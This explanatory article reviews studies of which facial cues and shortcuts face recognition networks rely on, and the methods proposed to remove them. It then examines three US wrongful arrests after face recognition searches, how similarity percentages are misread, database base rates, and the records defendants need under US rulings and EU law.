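In *What makes you, you?*, Ferrari, Serpentoni and colleagues (2022) changed parts of the face and left the rest of the photograph alone. Their software fits a 3D face model, made of small triangles, to two photographs, so that each triangle on one face corresponds to a triangle on the other. It then copies the triangles that make up the eyes, nose or mouth from one face to the other, leaves out any hidden by hair or a turned head, and blends the edges.

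VGG-Face, a network trained to name 2,622 people, classified the resulting images. The photographs showed 50 of these people, with four images of each. In the control condition, the part and the rest of the photograph belonged to the same person. In the main test, the part came from a different person, called the donor.

| Part replaced | Own part: named correctly | Donor's part: named as the original person | Donor's part: named as the donor |
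|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 96.2% | – |
| Eyes and eyebrows | 94.5% | 32.9% | 1.1% |
| Nose | 92.7% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Mouth | 94.7% | 92.5% | 0% |
| Whole face | 96.2% | 3.7% | 37.8% |

Replacing a person's nose with a stranger's lowers accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, while the control, replacing it with the person's own nose from another photograph, lowers it by 3.7. Nearly all of the drop therefore seems to come from the editing. For the eyes, the editing explains about two points of a 63-point drop. The eye region includes the eyebrows and may be larger than the others, which could explain some of its effect but probably not such a large difference.

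Replacing only the eyes with a donor's rarely made the network identify the image as the donor. In about two thirds of cases, it identified the image as a third person. Even with the donor's whole face, it identified the donor only 37.8% of the time, and more often when both people were of the same sex (51.1%) than when they weren't (21.6%). The hair and head shape around the face evidently still affected the result, as in Nirkin's face swaps.

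The researchers also searched a gallery of 50 people with three other networks, using cosine scores. These networks matched 65.8% to 86.6% of the whole-face swaps to the donor. Ferrari and colleagues attribute the difference to the tighter crops used to train these networks. That is plausible, but the smaller gallery may also contribute, since picking the right person out of 50 is much easier than picking one out of 2,622.

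### Exchanging shape and texture

Some cues can't be cut out, because they cover the whole face. Plesko, Goldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Shape vs. Texture*, used synthetic faces whose 3D shape and surface texture they could control separately. They swapped these between identities, then compared how four recognition networks responded when only the texture was right and when only the shape was right. The networks tended to favour texture. When the researchers covered parts of the faces, recognition by texture depended more on the area around the eyes, while recognition by shape drew more evenly on the whole face.

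A preference for texture isn't a shortcut in itself, because skin texture is a characteristic of the person. But make-up, stubble and shadows also change how skin looks in an ordinary photograph, so a network that relies on texture may be more affected by them.

The preference also doesn't mean that shape is unimportant. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that such tests show which cue wins when two cues disagree, but don't measure how much ordinary recognition depends on each. Suppose matching texture adds 0.6 to a score and matching shape adds 0.4. Texture then wins whenever the two conflict, but reaching a threshold of 0.7 requires both.

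Banerjee, Scheirer and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Impact of Shape & Context on the Face Recognition Performance*, changed only the shape by rendering each texture on three 3D head models, seen from the front and from increasingly sideways angles. A recognition network matched images with the same texture less reliably when the head shapes differed, and the drop in reliability grew as the head turned. So this network responded to shape, at least in views where the profile shows.

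Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception in models* that networks trained on face photographs could barely recognise faces from geometry alone, while networks trained on faces without texture easily recognised textured ones.

### Synthetic faces judged by people

Studies that compare accuracy across groups usually use real photographs, in which sex or ancestry may be correlated with age, pose or lighting. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, used an image generator to vary these factors separately. They generated 1,000 random faces and kept 100 that looked realistic and differed in shape. They made six versions of each, one man and one woman for each of three apparent ancestries (White, Black and East Asian). They then changed the pose, lighting, age or expression of these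 600 faces, one attribute at a time, which gave 10,200 images.

A generated face has no true identity, so the researchers relied on people to judge whether the faces in each pair matched. Nine annotators rated each of 48,000 pairs, from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings for each pair and averaged the other five. They also removed pairs with faces that looked too artificial, which left 11,682 pairs meant to show one person and 35,406 meant to show two.

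All three networks tested made the fewest errors on White faces. When pose varied, one network did markedly worse on Black women than on any other group. When age varied, all three did worst on Black men. Changes in pose and expression affected the networks more than changes in age or lighting.

The lighting result doesn't rule out a lighting shortcut. Liang and colleagues always compared an altered picture with an unaltered one, which measures how well networks tolerate a change of light. To test whether shared light makes networks mistake strangers for the same person, they would also have to compare pictures of two strangers both lit strongly from the left.

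### What if the edit changes the identity?

The main objection to all these experiments is that an edit may change more than the intended attribute. Making a face look older could also change its shape or add glasses, and a lower score would then be correct. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their generator sometimes changes other attributes or leaves artefacts. The human ratings help because a pair no longer counts as genuine if the annotators think the edit has produced a different person.

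The same cues can mislead both annotators and a network. Pictures generated from one starting face often have nearly identical hair, which may lead people to think they show the same person. The researchers repeated the analysis with the hair removed and found similar trends. They also couldn't ensure that the annotators came from different parts of the world, which matters because people recognise faces from their own group more easily.

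Automatic checks take less work, and several are needed because they catch different faults. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) counts how often a face detector fails on the edited pictures, and uses a face recognition network to check whether they still show the same person. An older editing method scored slightly higher on the identity check, at 95.1%, but the detector failed on its pictures much more often. The identity check is somewhat circular in a search for shortcuts, because if the recognition network also relies on hair, it will treat any change of hairstyle as a change of identity.

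*Beyond FID* (Nierula, Melnik and colleagues, 2026) compared human judgements with FID, a common score for how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones. FID ranked overall quality reliably but missed local faults in glasses and skin texture, which strongly affected whether people thought a face was real. Someone using generated images to test whether glasses are a shortcut should therefore inspect the images as well as the score. Repeating the test on a smaller set of real photographs, of the same volunteers with and without the glasses, would answer the objection more fully.

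### Tighter crops can remove useful information

Once a test has confirmed that a system uses the background, the obvious remedy is to crop more tightly or black out everything except the face. This is easy to do, but it also removes parts of the head.

Ferrari, Lisanti and colleagues (2017), in *Investigating Nuisance Factors in Face Recognition with DCNN Representation*, compared crops of the whole head with tight crops from the chin to just above the eyebrows. They trained the AlexNet network on 2.6 million images and tested it on IJB-A, a benchmark of difficult photographs and video frames. At a false match rate of 1%, the network accepted 86.2% of genuine comparisons when trained and tested on whole-head crops, and 77.9% when trained and tested on tight crops. When software aligned the faces first, as current systems do, the figures were 85.0% and 80.8%.

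The best crop contained exactly the whole head. Making it smaller hurt performance more than making it larger, and hiding the forehead and eyebrows hurt more than hiding the lower face. This suggests that much of the benefit of wide crops came from the head itself. But wide crops weren't always better. On a benchmark of YouTube videos, the network trained on tight crops did best. The researchers suspect that averaging many frames also averaged in the background.

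The area around a face can raise recognition accuracy without being a reliable sign of identity. *Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections* (2017) found that whole-head crops beat face-only crops by about 10 percentage points. Albums often contain several pictures from the same evening, when a person's hair and surroundings are likely to look similar, so part of that advantage may disappear in pictures taken a year later.

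Training a network on images with more context doesn't necessarily make it depend on that context, however. Banerjee and colleagues combined 111,276 real photographs with the same number of rendered faces. One version surrounded the rendered faces with black, and another gave them hair, clothes and a background. The network trained on the second version was more accurate on IJB-B, a successor to IJB-A, even when an image generator had invented the surroundings. The researchers think the added variety made the network more robust. It may have learned to ignore backgrounds because it saw many of them, or to use hair that helps on this benchmark. Both explanations are consistent with the higher accuracy, but the test with two walls could distinguish them.

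### Replacing backgrounds and collecting more varied photographs

Developers can also keep the same crop and make the background useless as a cue. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) describes a method for ordinary image classifiers. A small network learns to separate objects from backgrounds, a second one fills the holes the objects leave, and the software pastes each object onto randomly chosen backgrounds during training.

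They tested it on Waterbirds, a benchmark in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The table shows accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The second column gives results for training data with no waterbirds over land or landbirds over water.

| Training method | Some counterexamples | No counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
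| Retraining the last layer on balanced data | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Best earlier method that edits images | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Background swapping | over 92% | about 92% |

The second column matters for face recognition because a dataset may contain only one studio's pictures of a newsreader. Background swapping creates the missing counterexamples. It required rough outlines of the birds in only 287 images, about 5% of the training data. Telling Qwen3-VL, a general model, to ignore the background worked less well, reaching 70.6% on its worst combination of bird and background.

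Roder and Schweighofer did not test faces. Applying their method to faces would require cutting around hair accurately, and the skin would still show the original room's lighting.

Photographing each person on different days and with different cameras changes the background, light and image quality together, and also addresses differences between devices. Ferrari and colleagues found in 2017 that accuracy fell when a search compared still photographs with video frames, and recommended including video in the training data. Repeated photography takes a lot of effort because the same volunteers have to return several times, and developers can't easily do it for the millions of people in a web collection.

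More varied data may not remove the effect of a cue that hides part of the face. *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced* (2024) describes networks trained on 12 photographs of each man, six clean-shaven and six with facial hair. Accuracy still differed among clean-shaven, bearded and mixed pairs of photographs, and changing the proportion of clean-shaven photographs in the training data had little effect on these differences.

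### Training for features that work in every group

*Invariant Feature Regularization for Fair Face Recognition* (Ma, Yue and colleagues, 2023) aims to remove shortcuts without anyone having to identify them first. In its example, a common training set tends to have less varied photographs of each non-Caucasian person, often with the same hairstyle. Hair therefore helps the network identify people in this group, but is less reliable for people whose hairstyle changes between photographs.

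Their method first trains the network normally for one pass through the data. It then freezes the network and searches for a way to divide the people in the training set into two groups so that the network's features work much better in one than in the other. If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the losses in the two groups, the search maximises

$$L_1 + L_2 + \lambda\,\text{Var}(L_1, L_2)$$

The variance is large when the losses differ. It is 0.04 for losses of 0.2 and 0.6, and zero for two losses of 0.4.

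Next, the method trains the network again, with a penalty for features that don't work equally well in both groups:

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{2}\left[L_k + \lambda\left(\frac{\partial L_k}{\partial w}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $w$ multiplies all the network's outputs, and the slope is taken at $w = 1$. Larger outputs mean more confident answers. Suppose the network relies on hair. In the group where hair rarely changes, more confidence would lower the loss, and the slope is −0.4. In the other group the network is often confidently wrong, and the slope is +0.4. In ordinary training these slopes cancel. The penalty adds their squares, which gives 0.32, so it still pushes the network towards features that justify the same confidence in both groups.

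The method then looks for another division and trains against all the divisions found so far. Using three divisions worked best. The first mostly separated men from women, although the method had no gender labels. Adjusting only for known racial groups would have left the difference between men and women in place.

The table shows the share of genuine pairs that a ResNet-50 network accepted on a benchmark of 242,000 people, at a fixed false match rate.

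| Group | Ordinary ArcFace training | With the invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| African | 74.5% | 77.0% |
| Caucasian | 84.4% | 85.3% |
| South Asian | 81.5% | 82.9% |
| East Asian | 53.3% | 54.9% |

Every group improved, so the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy didn't arise. But the gap between the best and worst groups shrank only from 31.2 to 30.4 percentage points. Dividing people by their real race and sex labels gave an average of 74.8%, almost the same as the 75.0% from the learned divisions. The method doesn't need those labels, but it makes training more complicated.

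It is less clear whether the network stopped relying on hair. Ma and colleagues show Grad-CAM maps in which the marked area moves from the hair to the face during training, but such maps can mark the wrong place. Changing the hair in test photographs and comparing the scores before and after training would give better evidence.

The method can also miss a shortcut because it groups people rather than individual photographs. If each person's training photographs were all taken in a single session, the lighting would identify people equally well in every possible group. The losses would then not differ between groups, and the penalty would not remove the shortcut.

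### Checking for a second cue

Photographs from the same session share several cues. After a developer replaces the newsreader's background, the bluish light and the studio camera's sharpness are still common to the photographs, and the network may even use them more. Gradient reversal and beard-dependent thresholds also leave other cues in place.

A held-out test should therefore vary the whole photo session. The testers photograph each volunteer in at least two sessions, using several rooms and lamps and cameras that the developers never used. They assign people to sessions at random, because colleagues or relatives who come together may really look alike. They then compare how similar the system rates strangers from the same session and strangers from different sessions, and check that it still recognises the same person across sessions.

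Suppose that before the repair, the network wrongly matches 0.60% of pairs of strangers photographed in the same session and 0.10% of pairs photographed in different sessions. After the developers replace the backgrounds in the training data and retrain the network, the rates are 0.35% and 0.10%. Half of the excess remains, so the network must be using something else that photographs from the same session share. The testers can detect that shared feature without knowing what it is. Because retraining can shift all the scores, they need to set a new threshold for the repaired network, here one that keeps the different-session rate at 0.10%.

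Developers who try many remedies also need test photographs that they didn't use to choose between them. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, one of the winning settings in a large comparison slightly blurred everything outside the face. Its equal error rate was 0.017 percentage points lower than that of the file format's standard setting on the images used to select it, but 0.16 points higher on a different collection.

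## Can a false match in a police search be explained afterwards?

Someone can test why a system matched two faces only if they can run that system on edited versions of the photographs. A person who was wrongfully arrested usually has only a police report, which sometimes includes a percentage. In three recent US cases, little else became public.

### Three arrests

In November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) gives Robert Dillon's side of what followed. A police officer used a phone to photograph the surveillance video on a computer screen. Dillon's lawyers believe the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched with these photographs, in which the face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant then reported that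 Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away, was "a 93% match on facial features".

Dillon told the detective by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The restaurant's manager, who had described the suspect as a regular customer, picked Dillon's photograph from a set of six. The detective's warrant application included the 93% and the manager's choice. According to the complaint, the application left out the phone call, the suspect's regular visits and a licence plate camera search that had found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county. Police arrested him on 26 August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October.

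In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville bought a car in a supermarket car park and later learned it was stolen. According to a police report cited by Action News Jax, investigators compared surveillance footage with a photograph of Jalil Richardson, who lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. The buyer and his brother, who had each spent about 30 minutes with the seller, both picked Richardson from photo lineups. Richardson spent 33 days in custody in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. Prosecutors dropped the case after his lawyer produced timesheets showing Richardson had been at work.

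Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, became a suspect in a series of bank frauds around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake identity card that a suspect had used through Clearview AI, a commercial tool with billions of photographs collected from the internet. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* describes the result as a photograph of Lipps from social media. No similarity score for the match has become public.

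Fargo's police chief admitted that the city's detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance pictures, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). A detective wrote that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. Lipps was in custody for nearly six months, for part of that time also over unrelated probation violations, until bank records placed her in Tennessee. She is suing the city, which denies breaking the law.

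### Why a 93% match isn't a 93% chance

Both percentages come from officials' descriptions of the searches, and neither search record is public. The 93% figure in the detective's notes and the warrant application is the one the sergeant had given him. The State Attorney's Office gave Action News Jax the 85% figure for Richardson.

TheGrio (2026) misdescribed the second figure when it reported that the software had identified Richardson "with 85% accuracy". Accuracy is how often an algorithm is right over many comparisons, whereas this figure was the score for a single pair of photographs. The sheriff's office called the score "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are", which could also mislead people into reading it as the chance that the two photographs show the same person.

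Developers can display a similarity score on any scale. Suppose one product converts the cosine into a percentage with the formula (1 + cosine)/2, and another multiplies it by 100. A cosine of 0.86 appears as 93% in the first product and 86% in the second. Two unrelated faces with a cosine of 0 would get 50% in the first. Nobody has published the formula behind the two Jacksonville figures.

Even with a known scale, the probability that a match is correct depends on how many of the comparisons are genuine pairs. Let $\pi$ be that share, $f$ the false match rate and $m$ the false non-match rate. Then

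$$P(\text{same person} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}$$

A threshold might have a false match rate of one in a million. Assuming for simplicity that the system never misses a genuine pair, only about one match in a billion is wrong at a passport gate where 999 of every 1,000 travellers carry their own passport. If police use the same threshold to search 40 million photographs, one of which shows the culprit, the search returns the culprit and about 40 strangers. A candidate picked at random from that list has a 1 in 41 chance (2.4%) of being the culprit. If the culprit isn't in the database, the chance is zero.

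A candidate who scores far above all the others is a stronger lead than this average suggests. But investigators can only see that if they receive the other scores. Dillon's lawyers believe that the sergeant didn't pass on those scores, or even tell the detective how many candidates there were.

### How many strangers does a large database return?

The figure of 40 million is realistic. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* puts FACES, a database run by the sheriff of Pinellas County in Florida, at about 15 million booking photographs and 25 million driving licence photographs. The expected number of false candidates is the number of photographs multiplied by the false match rate:

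| Photographs searched | False match rate 1 in 1 million | False match rate 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million | 1.6 | 0.016 |
| 40 million | 40 | 0.4 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 10 |

This assumes that all comparisons behave alike, which they don't. One person may have several photographs in the database, so false candidates can come in groups. The false match rate also differs between groups of people. And these rates usually come from tests on fairly good photographs, so they may not apply to a picture of a screen.

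Leading algorithms can do much better than one in a million on good photographs. In the NIST test with 1.6 million people, at most 0.3% of searches for someone who isn't in the gallery return a candidate. If the same threshold were used on 40 million photographs and false matches grew in proportion, about 7% of such searches would return a stranger.

But that holds only if the system uses a threshold. A system that always returns its best 50 candidates will return 50 strangers whenever the culprit isn't in the database. A better algorithm only changes which strangers appear on the list, and a larger database makes it more likely that one of them closely resembles the culprit.

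### Rival explanations for the three errors

No known public record attributes any of the three errors to a shortcut. Lipps's lawyers did use the word in a statement quoted in KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026), but they meant that an officer had used face recognition instead of doing basic police work. Dillon's complaint lists screen glare, shadows and colour distortion as reasons the search was unreliable, but doesn't claim that the algorithm used any of them as evidence of identity.

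Glare from the computer screen is an unlikely shortcut in Dillon's case, because a shared cue has to appear in both photographs and the other was apparently a booking photograph. Loss of detail in a dark, blurred picture is a more plausible explanation. Similar hair or beards could also have raised the score, as they do for strangers in MORPH, but nobody outside the investigation can check this without the two pictures.

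In Richardson's case, the witnesses' choices offer some support for a real resemblance. If the algorithm had matched him because of something like the lighting, two people who had each spent half an hour with the seller would have had less reason to pick him. But their choices are weaker evidence than they seem, because police normally fill a lineup with people who resemble the suspect. Dillon's lawyers point out that a candidate chosen by face recognition resembles the culprit, while the others only resemble the candidate. A witness who picks the closest face will therefore tend to pick the candidate, even if the candidate is only a lookalike.

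The lineup therefore can't independently confirm the match, though police and prosecutors treated it as separate evidence in both Jacksonville cases. According to the complaint, police used such a lineup in more than half of the 15 known US wrongful arrests that followed a face recognition error. Human confirmation helps to explain why police arrested an innocent person, but not why the software returned that person.

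The software may not have made an error in Lipps's case. If the fraudster put a photograph of Lipps on the fake card, Clearview AI correctly found the person in the picture, and the detectives wrongly assumed that she was the person using the card. The card could also have shown the fraudster or somebody else who looks like Lipps. The police chief said only that the person shown on a fake card is not necessarily the person who uses it.

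In Jacksonville, police arrested the wrong man after a correct match. According to Biometric Update, a sex offender sent an undercover officer two photographs copied from another man's Facebook page. Police searched FACES with the photographs, and it identified the man in them, whom they arrested. Because the match was correct, a better face recognition network would have made it too.

Accounts also differ on which pictures investigators compared in Richardson's case. Biometric Update, citing the television station WSOC, reports that a deputy matched the surveillance footage against a fake Georgia identity card used in the sale. The police report cited by Action News Jax mentions only a comparison with Richardson's photograph. If the card was involved, the 85% could refer to a different pair of images from the one most reporters assume.

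### What an outside examiner would need

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A poor image can make two moderately similar faces score higher, and a large database is likely to contain a moderately similar face. An examiner would need the following records to separate the causes.

| What the examiner needs | Why | What is known in Dillon's case |
|---|---|---|
| The image as submitted, with any edits | A sharpened or re-exported picture gives a different embedding | Probably phone photographs of a screen |
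| The aligned crop | The software may have misplaced the eyes on a turned face, or included background | Not known |
| The software and its version | Another version may give different scores | Unclear |
| The threshold, or the fixed length of the list | A "match" may only be the best of a poor list | Not known |
| The full candidate list with scores | It shows how far the candidate stood out | The detective apparently never received it |
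| Permission to run altered images | Without it, nobody can measure the effect of a cue | None known |

Even the name of the software is uncertain. The original complaint, filed in June 2026, said police had used FACES. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed a month later, no longer lists the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant and describes FACES as one of the systems available to the Jacksonville office. According to KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*, Fargo's police department first attributed the match in Lipps's case to a state intelligence centre's tool and only later to West Fargo's.

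If the supplier has replaced the network since the search, running the photographs again tests the new network, so a low score would not prove that the old one had made an unusual mistake.

With all of these records, the examiner could run a separate test for each explanation:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Real resemblance | Search with clearer frames of the same suspect | The innocent person still scores high |
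| Poor image | Degrade photographs of other people in the same way and search with them | The innocent person often appears for them too |
| Shared cue | Change the cue in one photograph, and make an unrelated edit of the same size as a control | The score falls much more than in the control |
| Large database | Look at the scores of the other candidates | Many strangers score nearly as high |
| Human selection | Compare the list with what the analyst passed on | The analyst chose someone from further down, or left out close rivals |

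Clearer frames might have existed in Dillon's case. His lawyers note that the detective never looked for footage of earlier visits, although the manager had described the suspect as a regular customer. Police could have searched with any such frames before asking for a warrant.

Saliency maps, despite their limits, could help the examiner choose which cues to edit. To use a masking method such as CorrRISE, the examiner would need either the police agency to allow about 1,000 test searches per image pair or the supplier to provide a copy of the same software version.

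Even a successful test wouldn't always identify a single cause, because a match may depend on both a shared cue and some resemblance between the faces.

### What defendants have obtained

In a criminal trial, the defence normally gets such records through discovery, in which each side must disclose evidence to the other. In all three cases, prosecutors dropped the charges before a trial. Timesheets and bank records proved that Richardson and Lipps had been elsewhere, so nobody needed to explain the match. A civil lawsuit has its own discovery, so it can reopen the question, but the plaintiffs mainly need to show what the police did with the result.

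Willie Allen Lynch went to trial after Jacksonville detectives searched FACES with a poor photograph in 2015. The software reported low confidence in the match, according to Dillon's complaint, but an analyst sent officers Lynch's photograph as the likely culprit. The analyst testified that she didn't understand how the algorithm worked. Lynch did not get the photographs of the other candidates, and without them he could hardly show that those people resembled him. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeals court upheld his conviction, partly because he could not show this resemblance.

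A New Jersey appeals court took a different view in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). New Jersey's intelligence centre had found no match for a robbery suspect, so a detective sent the video to the New York police. An officer there chose a still frame, ran a search and named Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked him from photo lineups. His lawyers asked for the original and edited images, the ranked candidate list with scores, the software's error rates and its source code, among other things. The court ruled that he was entitled to information about how the software worked and which database it had searched, because he needed it to challenge how reliable the identification was.

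Arteaga's request covers most of the records an examiner would need. But documents alone don't let an expert run altered images through the system, and the ruling binds only courts in New Jersey. When an outside agency ran the search, as in his case, the prosecutors may not have the records.

Later rulings have dealt more with how police may use a match. Cleveland police ran a Clearview AI search that returned several candidates, then applied for a warrant to search the home of one of them, Qeyeon Tolbert, without mentioning the Clearview search. According to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*, police found a gun there, but the trial judge ruled it inadmissible.

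In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud after a face recognition match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge held that the constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI. The ruling gives police a strong reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't give Osorio access to the software or require anyone to find out why it returned his photograph.

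Some police policies now require better records. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* requires officers to submit all images from an incident and to document their requests in the investigative report. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet requires agencies to keep records of every face recognition examination, in line with the rules on evidence that could help a defendant. If Fargo had followed such a policy in 2025, its detectives would have been more likely to notice that nobody had searched with the surveillance pictures.

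### What European law requires

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 governs police use of personal data. It requires agencies to log when someone consults or discloses data in an automated system and, as far as possible, who did so. It also forbids decisions with adverse legal effects that rest solely on automated processing, unless a law allows them and gives the person affected at least the right to human intervention. Neither rule requires police to keep similarity scores or find out what caused a match.

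The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets more specific rules for systems that identify people remotely by their faces. The log must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. At least two qualified people must confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, though national law can exempt police. Police must also document each search of recorded footage in the case file, and may not base a decision that harms someone solely on the result. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including these, to December 2027 at the earliest.

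The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. Subject to exceptions in other laws, they can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. For someone in Dillon's position, a full answer might be that a search returned his photograph, a sergeant forwarded it and a witness picked him. The log would also show which image the police had searched with, but the Act's minimum requirements for the log don't include the scores or the other candidates.
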